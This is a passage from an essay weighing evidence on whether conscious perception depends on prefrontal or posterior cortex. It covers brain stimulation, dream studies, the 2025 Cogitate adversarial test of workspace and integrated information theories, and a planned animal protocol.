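Some other causal evidence concerns arousal more than perception. Michel cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers woke anaesthetised rats by delivering a drug to the PFC, while the same treatment in two parietal areas did not wake them. *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia* later reported that animals woke more slowly when researchers inactivated the PFC, but not when they inactivated parietal cortex. These results make it harder to treat the PFC as irrelevant to consciousness, but they are also consistent with its being only a background condition for consciousness.

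### What electrical stimulation produces

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain of an awake patient to find out which areas to avoid damaging. Boly and colleagues give the results more weight than brain scans because stimulation shows what happens when activity in an area changes. Faces, for example, activate large areas of the temporal and occipital lobes on both sides of the brain, but electrical stimulation disrupts face perception only when applied to the right fusiform face area.

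Stimulation elicits experiences far more reliably at the back of the brain than at the front. In early visual areas it produces flashes of light, and behind the central sulcus it produces feelings of touch. At other posterior sites it produces visual motion, an urge to move or, in one case, an out-of-body experience. In some areas near the midline at the back, stimulation produces no experience. Most frontal sites produce no change in experience, though stimulating them can cause involuntary movements or interfere with a task.

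Stimulating the front of the brain does sometimes produce experiences. Stimulation of the middle and inferior frontal gyri has occasionally caused complex visual hallucinations. Stimulating the anterior cingulate gave patients a will to persevere, and stimulating a site slightly further back in the cingulate produced intrusive thoughts. Boly and colleagues suggest that the frontal current may have caused the hallucinations by changing activity elsewhere in the brain. This is possible, but current applied at the back also spreads through networks, so indirect effects might explain some of the posterior hallucinations too.

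Michel objects that surgeons often rely on patients to mention changes, and patients may not notice some of them. In a 2005 case, researchers stimulated a pathway that ends in the lateral PFC while a patient tried to mark the middle of a line. The patient began to neglect one side of space, which would probably have gone unnoticed without the task. It is reasonable to worry that surgeons miss such deficits, but this doesn't explain why frontal stimulation so rarely adds anything to experience.

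The way prefrontal neurons represent information may help explain that. Many of them respond to mixtures of features, tasks and contexts, and the information may be spread across the whole PFC. A current that excites thousands of neighbouring neurons at once might then produce no meaningful pattern, whereas in visual cortex neighbouring neurons often respond to similar things. Some theories also don't require the PFC to contain the percept. Michel compares the PFC on such theories to a light switch, which determines whether the light is on but not which objects it illuminates. Stimulating the PFC would then be unlikely to make a face appear, but it should sometimes make one disappear. The silent frontal sites are harder to explain if the PFC holds its own detailed copy of the percept, as Dehaene predicts.

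### Waking people from dreams

Sleep lets researchers compare experience with its absence while the person has no task. For *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Siclari, Baird and colleagues woke people repeatedly through the night and asked whether they had just been experiencing anything. A net of 256 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The first experiment involved 32 people and 233 awakenings, and the second involved 7 trained people and 815 awakenings.

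When people reported a dream, slow activity between 1 and 4 cycles per second had been weaker over parietal and occipital cortex. This slow activity reflects neurons repeatedly falling silent together. The same difference appeared in both non-REM sleep and REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and the most frequent dreams. It also appeared when people were sure they had been dreaming but couldn't remember what about, which suggests that the posterior change is related to having the dream rather than remembering it. When people recalled the content, fast activity was stronger in frontal and parietal areas.

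In a third experiment, the researchers monitored the posterior signal in seven new people during non-REM sleep and woke them when it crossed a threshold. They predicted a dream 36 times and were right 33 times, and they predicted no experience 26 times and were right 21 times. That is 87% overall, though Boly and colleagues report 85%. The researchers used only posterior electrodes and made predictions only when the signal was clear. The results show that activity at the back of the brain can help predict dreaming, but not that activity at the front would have predicted it less well.

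During dreams, fast activity also increased in lateral frontal cortex in non-REM sleep, and in frontal and temporal regions in REM sleep. Fast activity was greater at the front of the brain when dreams were more thought-like, and at the back when they were more perceptual. Michel and Morales cite a range of other studies that found prefrontal activity during dreams. In The Scientist's article *Scientists Identify More Precise Neural Correlates of Dreaming*, the sleep researcher Robert Stickgold said the data showed that the hot zone was involved in dreaming, but that it went too far to say that consciousness rests on a restricted posterior region.

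Later attempts to repeat the finding have given mixed results. In *The Dream Catcher experiment* (2020), Wong, Noreika and colleagues split into two teams. One team prepared 54 one-minute recordings of non-REM sleep from nine people, half from just before a dream report and half from just before a report of no experience. The other team, which included Boly's co-author Naotsugu Tsuchiya, tried to tell the two kinds apart from the strength of slow and fast brain activity. They did no better than chance, even as the first team gradually revealed how the recordings were grouped.

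Wong and colleagues' failure doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two experiments differed in several ways, including that Wong and colleagues used only simple, static dreams and an algorithm that had to find two groups without being trained on examples. But *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a critical commentary, points to other inconsistent findings. *EEG microstates of dreams*, which classified brain activity by its spatial pattern instead of its frequency, even linked dreaming to a pattern arising mainly in prefrontal areas. The posterior signal remains a promising marker of dreaming, but the 87% probably overstates how well it would work elsewhere.

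### Reading brain scans backwards

Boly and colleagues also used Neurosynth, a database of brain activity locations extracted automatically from thousands of published studies. When they asked which areas tend to be active in studies that use the word "conscious", the results included parts of the frontal cortex. When they instead asked how likely a study was to use the word, given activity in a certain area, the results no longer included those frontal areas.

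The second question is a reverse inference, and Bayes' theorem connects it to the first:

P(term | activity) = P(activity | term) × P(term) / P(activity)

An area scores highly only if it is active in studies of the topic and relatively inactive in other studies. The fusiform face area scored highly for faces, with a probability of 0.88. The frontal peak from the first search best predicted the words "phonological" (0.76) and "task" (0.63).

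This supports the view that the frontal area isn't specific to consciousness, but an area can be necessary for something without being specific to it. In an invented example, one area is active in 90% of studies of consciousness and 80% of other studies, while a second is active in 40% and 5%. If both kinds of study are equally common, a study that finds activity in the first area has a 53% chance of being about consciousness, compared with 89% for the second. Yet the first area is active far more often than the second in studies of consciousness. An area that is active in many kinds of study, like the PFC, will tend to do badly on this test whether or not experience depends on it.

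Another problem is that the label "conscious" identifies papers about consciousness rather than the presence of experience, since nearly everyone in these studies was awake and experiencing something. Boly and colleagues acknowledge that researchers choose the labels and that the database records only peaks of activity. They present the method partly as a way to generate hypotheses, and it's better suited to that than to settling where consciousness occurs.

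### How much a null result shows

Several findings against a role for the PFC in conscious perception are failures to detect a difference. In a 2005 experiment by Tse and others, people in a scanner viewed masked targets without reporting them, and only visual cortex was more active when the targets were visible. Michel and Morales reply that standard statistical tests limit how often researchers find an effect that isn't there, but not how often they miss a real one.

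Suppose that seeing a stimulus raises prefrontal activity, on average, by 0.3 standard deviations of the difference between the seen and unseen conditions. A researcher who tests 20 people in both conditions, using a two-sided paired test with a significance threshold of 0.05, has about a 25% chance of detecting the effect. The researcher would need about 90 people to raise that chance to 80%.

A null result is therefore almost as likely if the effect exists (about 75%) as if it doesn't (95%). If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a null result raises the probability that there is no effect to only about 56%. Several independent null results would count for more, but not if they all used a method that couldn't detect the relevant activity. Brain scanning may have this limitation if seeing a stimulus changes the pattern of prefrontal activity but not its overall level.

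Michel and Morales point to more sensitive recordings that did show prefrontal activity when people made no report. Both sides cite one of these, a 2015 study by Noy and others that used electrodes on the surface of the brain. Boly and colleagues stress that the task changed the frontal responses, whereas visual areas responded quickly to what people saw. Michel and Morales stress that frontal and parietal areas still responded without a report, although the signal was less than a third as strong as in visual areas.

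Small samples weaken evidence for the prefrontal side as well. Lau and Passingham's finding of no difference in visual cortex between more and less visible shapes was also a null imaging result, and Michel warns against reading it as proof that no difference existed. The argument about sensitivity also doesn't explain the surgical cases, because a theory on which all experience depends on the PFC predicts a drastic change after its removal, not a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

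It also creates a problem for GNWT. Ignition is supposed to involve a large network, so it ought to be fairly easy to detect. Michel accepts that the prefrontal activity that accompanies consciousness may be subtler than workspace theorists assumed. If so, the null results don't rule out a role for the PFC, but they make it less likely that this role involves the large burst of activity that first drew attention to the region.

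## The preregistered test of 2025 and direct recordings from the brain

When a signal fails to appear, a theory's defenders can say that the theory never required it. To prevent this, the Cogitate consortium had Dehaene, for GNWT, and Tononi, Koch and Boly, for IIT, agree in advance on what each theory predicted and which results would count as failures. Researchers neutral between the theories then collected and analysed the data, and Ferrante and colleagues published the results in April 2025.

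All 256 participants did the same task. In the fMRI group, 120 people did it in a scanner that locates brain activity well but tracks changes in it slowly. Another 102 did it under magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains. For fMRI and MEG, the researchers used a third of the data to refine their analyses and tested the predictions on the rest.

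Participants saw easily visible faces, objects, letters and false fonts (made-up symbols that look like letters), one at a time, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Each image faced left, right or forward. In each block, participants watched for either a particular face and a particular object or a particular letter and a particular false font, so the other two categories were irrelevant to the task.

### Category without detail

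The first prediction was about where the brain holds the content of an experience. The researchers trained a classifier to tell faces from objects when the images were irrelevant to the task, then tested it when they were relevant. Using recordings from intracranial electrodes at the back of the brain, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time, for roughly as long as the image stayed on the screen. Using recordings from the PFC, it was right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Using brain scans, it was right about 75% of the time for the back of the brain and 60% for the PFC.

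This supports GNWT, because the PFC carried information about what people saw even when that information didn't matter to the task. Ferrante and colleagues can't entirely rule out that people still paid some task-related attention to the categories. They could rule this out for orientation, which never mattered in any block, and GNWT also requires the PFC to carry information about orientation.

Intracranial recordings from the back of the brain could be used to identify which way a face was pointing with about 95% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Neither intracranial recordings nor scans of the PFC could be used to do this. MEG of the PFC gave 35% accuracy, slightly better than chance, but that signal may have leaked from areas further back. The PFC recordings also contained no detectable information about which particular face, object or symbol was on the screen. However, at the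 back of the brain, the same analysis found sustained information about the identity of objects and symbols but not of faces, so it could evidently miss things that people saw.

Dehaene had said that missing information about a face's tilt would be a serious problem for GNWT, and the orientation result comes close to that. How serious the problem is depends on whether the information was absent or the electrodes failed to detect it.

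A Bayes factor helps with part of this question. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no orientation information) / P(data | orientation information)

After seeing the data, a person should multiply their odds on the first hypothesis by this number. For the intracranial recordings of faces, the factor ranged from 5.11 to 8.65, depending on the analysis, compared with only about 1.3 in the earlier example of a non-significant result from 20 people. A person who began with even odds should end up between 84% and 90% confident that the signal contained no orientation information. But someone who began with ten-to-one odds that the information was there should still lean slightly that way, even after a factor of 8.65.

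A Bayes factor also applies only to the signal measured. Each of these electrodes picks up the combined activity of many neurons. If neighbouring prefrontal neurons prefer different orientations, their signals could cancel out, and the electrode would show no preference.

### No second ignition

The second prediction was about how the brain maintains an experience. According to Melloni and colleagues' 2023 protocol, GNWT requires ignition only when the contents of the workspace need updating. When a face appears, the PFC should ignite briefly and then fall quiet while the brain stores the content in a silent form, perhaps through temporary changes in the connections between neurons. When the face vanishes, the PFC should ignite again, because the person now sees a blank screen.

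Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded to the images, and none showed the predicted pair of responses. For every electrode, the Bayes factor favoured other patterns by more than three to one. The same analysis found the predicted responses at ten sites in visual cortex, so it could detect them. A looser, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both events, but it did so after 0.15 seconds, earlier than the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds the theory predicted.

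This is stronger evidence against GNWT than the failure to detect orientation in the PFC. The PFC responded well when the same images appeared, and detecting a large ignition should not require picking up subtle differences between neighbouring neurons.

IIT predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the experience, and the intracranial recordings met the agreed criteria for this. But the sustained activity was sparse. Only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes, and 8 of the 53 face-selective ones, showed activity that lasted as long as the image. Information about the direction of a face faded after about half a second, although people could presumably still see which way it was pointing. The MEG data did not support either theory's account of how content is maintained.

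### The missing synchrony at the back

IIT did worse on the third prediction, about connections between areas. Its proponents expected the causal structure of an experience to show up as synchrony, so that while someone looks at a face, face-selective areas would stay synchronised with the early visual areas V1 and V2 in the fast gamma range.

Ferrante and colleagues found some synchrony between these areas, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred at slower frequencies. Most of it arose because both areas responded to the image's appearance. They regard this result as the most direct challenge to IIT, because under the theory the state of the network, including its connectivity, specifies the experience.

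The evidence that sustained gamma synchrony was missing is weaker than the evidence that the second ignition was. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the PFC, and the intracranial Bayes factors ranged from 1.15 to 4.9. Starting from even odds, the probability that the synchrony was absent is therefore between 53% and 83%. MEG covers early visual cortex in everyone and also showed no sustained gamma synchrony, but noise makes this kind of synchrony hard to measure from outside the head. fMRI did show that the fusiform face area was connected with early visual cortex when people saw faces, but it is too slow to show whether the connection lasted.

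GNWT also failed its version of this test, which required brief synchrony between the PFC and the areas selective for faces or objects. The researchers then tried a different measure, which tracks whether two signals strengthen and weaken together. With this measure, the intracranial recordings showed brief connections between the PFC and both face- and object-selective areas at about the time GNWT predicted. Connections with early visual cortex were also brief, which again didn't fit IIT. Because this analysis was exploratory, it supports GNWT less strongly than a success on the agreed measure would have.

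### How the two camps replied

Lionel Naccache, Dehaene and other proponents of GNWT replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They argue that several of the analyses confirm key predictions of the theory, including a brief ignition 200 to 800 milliseconds after an image appears, however long it stays on the screen. The timing fits, although this window is wider than the preregistered one. But many theories would expect the PFC to respond when something new and obvious appears, so the response to the image's disappearance was the more distinctive prediction.

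Proponents say that the PFC should ignite only if the person notices the image disappear. The 2023 protocol already included this condition ("if this offset is consciously detected"). A separate experiment with a surprise memory test indicated that people were conscious of the irrelevant images, but remembering a face doesn't show that someone noticed when it vanished. Still, it would be odd if people routinely failed to notice that the only image on the screen had gone. The intracranial recordings also showed no second burst of category information when the images were relevant and people were paying attention to them.

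Tononi and Koch, jointly with Naccache and others, gave their side's interpretation of the results in a plan for a follow-up experiment on animals, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026). They count the results on location and duration in favour of IIT and accept that the sustained synchrony did not appear. They keep the synchrony prediction and plan to test it again with recordings from individual neurons, which is reasonable because the negative result came from only 12 electrodes.

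The same document changes what GNWT predicts. A second ignition is now only a "weak theoretical commitment", and the theory can pass the test without it. GNWT also now predicts that the workspace actively maintains the content for as long as the animal is conscious of it, whereas the 2023 protocol predicted that the content would go silent. The new prediction fits poorly with the human data, in which information about the category left the PFC within half a second while people were still looking at the image. To reconcile the prediction with these data, proponents might have to say that people had stopped being conscious of it.

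*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (Negro, 2024) uses the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science to explain when such changes are legitimate. A theory has a core that its supporters keep, and auxiliary hypotheses that connect the core to experiments. A failed prediction shows that something in the core or the auxiliary hypotheses is wrong, but not which part. Supporters can reasonably revise an auxiliary hypothesis if the new version makes further predictions and some of them come true. A research programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures.

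The core of GNWT is broadcasting, and the core of IIT is integrated information. The brain locations that each theory proposes are auxiliary hypotheses. Ferrante and colleagues say they tested the locations because researchers can't easily test either core directly. Since proponents of either theory could change its proposed location and keep its core, a failed or successful prediction is only limited evidence about the core. IIT's proponents had classed the decoding prediction as non-critical because their theory concerns information that exists for the system itself, not information that an experimenter can extract.

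Other theories make many of the same predictions about anatomy. Recurrent processing theory, for example, also predicts content at the back of the brain, and some higher-order theories predict it in the PFC. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that the experiment tested classes of prediction more than individual theories. The results can therefore count against a detailed copy of the percept in the PFC without showing which of the remaining theories is right.

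### What visible images can and can't test

Participants saw every image, so the experiment had no unseen trials for comparison. This design suits a test of whether a mechanism is necessary for experience. If people have an experience without the brain activity that a theory requires for it, that is evidence against the theory, as long as the recordings were sensitive enough to detect such activity.

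Finding the activity shows much less, because it might also occur when people don't see the image. Hesse and Tsao recorded from face cells in the temporal lobe of monkeys during binocular rivalry, and could decode both the image the monkey perceived and the one it didn't. So the 95% accuracy at the back of the brain doesn't show that the activity there is part of the NCC. Ferrante and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to challenge the two theories, not to find the NCC.

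Other recordings with clearly visible images had similar results. Stockart and colleagues reviewed 37 articles on human intracranial recordings and describe two earlier data sets, from 10 and 13 patients, in which content remained decodable in occipital and temporal areas for as long as the image was present. In the 10-patient data set, decodable content faded quickly in both the frontal and parietal lobes. This fits poorly with a simple contrast between front and back, because the parietal lobe belongs to the posterior hot zone.

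### Recording without reports

In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* (2022), Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues studied binocular rivalry in two macaques that had never learned to report what they saw. The researchers showed one eye a pattern moving up and the other a pattern moving down. The monkeys' eye movements indicated which direction they perceived, while a grid of electrodes recorded from neurons in the lower outer part of the PFC.

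The researchers first identified neurons that preferred one direction when the monkeys saw a single, unambiguous pattern. During rivalry, 277 of 364 such recordings (76%) showed more activity on average when the monkey perceived the preferred direction, and the difference was statistically significant for 147 of them (40%). Only 15 (4%) showed significantly more activity when the monkey was not aware of that direction. A classifier trained on unambiguous motion also identified which direction the monkey perceived during rivalry, with up to 95% accuracy when the researchers pooled the data from both animals.

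Sites that preferred opposite directions lay close together, so their signals could cancel out in a brain scan. This may explain why scans in no-report experiments found so little in the PFC. It is also a reason for caution about the missing orientation signal in the Cogitate patients.

Eye movements are a possible confound, since they followed the percept. In a control experiment, the monkeys kept their eyes still while watching a single moving pattern, and a classifier trained on trials with eye movements could still identify the direction of motion. This shows that the neurons carry information about motion, not just about eye movements. But the control involved no rivalry, so it doesn't directly show that the neurons follow the percept when the eyes are still. From half a second after the pattern appeared, the neurons distinguished the directions better when the eyes were free to move.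 Kapoor and colleagues conclude that this region carries a mixture of perceptual and eye-movement signals.

Human recordings without reports have so far supported the view that conscious perception depends on the back of the brain. Stockart and colleagues showed faint faces to 29 patients. In the first part of the experiment, patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face, and the researchers trained classifiers to separate seen from unseen faces. In the second part, patients delayed their response, and the classifiers still worked in every region the researchers examined.

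In the third part, patients made no report, and the faces appeared at two strengths, on the assumption that they would see the stronger ones more often. The classifiers could distinguish stronger from weaker faces using recordings from ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not from frontal or parietal cortex. The ventral signal therefore doesn't depend on reporting. It might still reflect the image's strength rather than whether the patient saw it, since both differed between the two sets of faces.

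Stockart and colleagues warn against treating the frontal result as evidence that the PFC is not part of the NCC, because their electrodes may have been too coarse. In another experiment, much finer electrodes in one person's parietal lobe showed that individual neurons responded more when the person felt a faint vibration. Their activity also varied with the vibration's strength when the person made no report. Nobody has yet made comparable no-report recordings from single neurons in the human PFC.

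Other teams have tried to separate perception from the movement used to report it. In one experiment, patients had to wait 650 milliseconds before they could prepare a response to faint striped patterns. The PFC still responded more to patterns they reported seeing. In a second such experiment, the outer side of the PFC responded early at some sites and late at others, and the researchers suggested that the early responses belong to the percept and the late ones to what follows. This is possible, but the delay postpones only the movement, because people could still decide straight away whether they had seen the pattern.

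### Pointers instead of copies

In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024), Ned Block questions how much we can learn from either result. Successful decoding might pick up a thought about the percept, as in the case of the bored monkey. Failed decoding might not rule out a role for the PFC, because it could contribute to consciousness without containing the percept. Stockart and colleagues cite Block for the proposal that the PFC holds "pointers" to representations in sensory cortex.

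A pointer is like a page number, which locates a passage without repeating its content. On this proposal, visual cortex represents the face and its orientation, and prefrontal activity only selects that representation. This could explain the Cogitate results quite well. Faces and objects activate partly different areas, so their pointers would differ and a classifier could tell them apart. A face turned left and a face turned right activate much the same area, so a coarse pointer might be identical for both. A pointer could also be active only briefly, when the image appears.

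The monkey recordings are harder to explain this way. Neurons that prefer upward motion and neurons that prefer downward motion can be in the same visual area, so the pointers would have to distinguish groups of neurons within it. If pointers can be that precise, they should also distinguish the two faces, and orientation would have been missing only because the patients' electrodes were too coarse to detect it.

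The proposal also conflicts with GNWT as Dehaene describes it, in which the PFC holds a detailed copy of the percept. It fits higher-order theories in which the PFC selects or indexes sensory content. But a theory that allows pointers to have any level of detail is compatible with almost any decoding result, so testing it requires interfering with the PFC.

### Interfering with the PFC

Gibbons and colleagues plan to do this in macaques and mice. The monkeys will look for a particular face or object among other images, and the mice will respond to either a striped pattern or a tone. In some sessions, the researchers will disturb the PFC during the first half-second of a stimulus irrelevant to the task. In the monkeys, they will stimulate the PFC electrically, and in the mice, they will silence it by using light to activate inhibitory neurons. They will check whether they can still decode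 the stimulus from parietal and sensory cortex.

GNWT passes if disturbing the PFC changes decoding from parietal cortex in monkeys, in either direction, and lowers it in mice. IIT passes if decoding stays above chance in parietal cortex, sensory cortex or both. For the mice, the possible results work out as follows:

| Decoding after the PFC is silenced | GNWT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged in parietal cortex and above chance | Fails | Passes |
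| Lower in parietal cortex but still above chance | Passes | Passes |
| At chance in parietal cortex, above chance in sensory cortex | Passes | Passes |
| At chance in both | Passes | Fails |

The two middle outcomes seem the most likely, because the PFC and parietal cortex are closely connected and sensory cortex should still respond to a picture or a tone. Both theories could therefore easily pass the test.

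Decoding is also an indirect measure of what the animal experiences. Silencing the PFC might change activity in parietal cortex without changing the experience, or abolish the experience while sensory cortex keeps processing the stimulus unconsciously. The monkey version includes some very brief images followed by masks, which the human study lacked, but the planned test of the PFC uses clearly visible images.

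The protocol, published in February 2026, contains only pilot recordings from the sensory cortex of mice and no results from disturbing the PFC. If disturbing the PFC left decoding from parietal cortex unchanged in both species, GNWT would fail a causal test of its anatomy. Its proponents could still argue that the workspace lies in parietal and temporal cortex, but they would be giving up the claim that set them apart from researchers who place conscious perception in the back of the brain.
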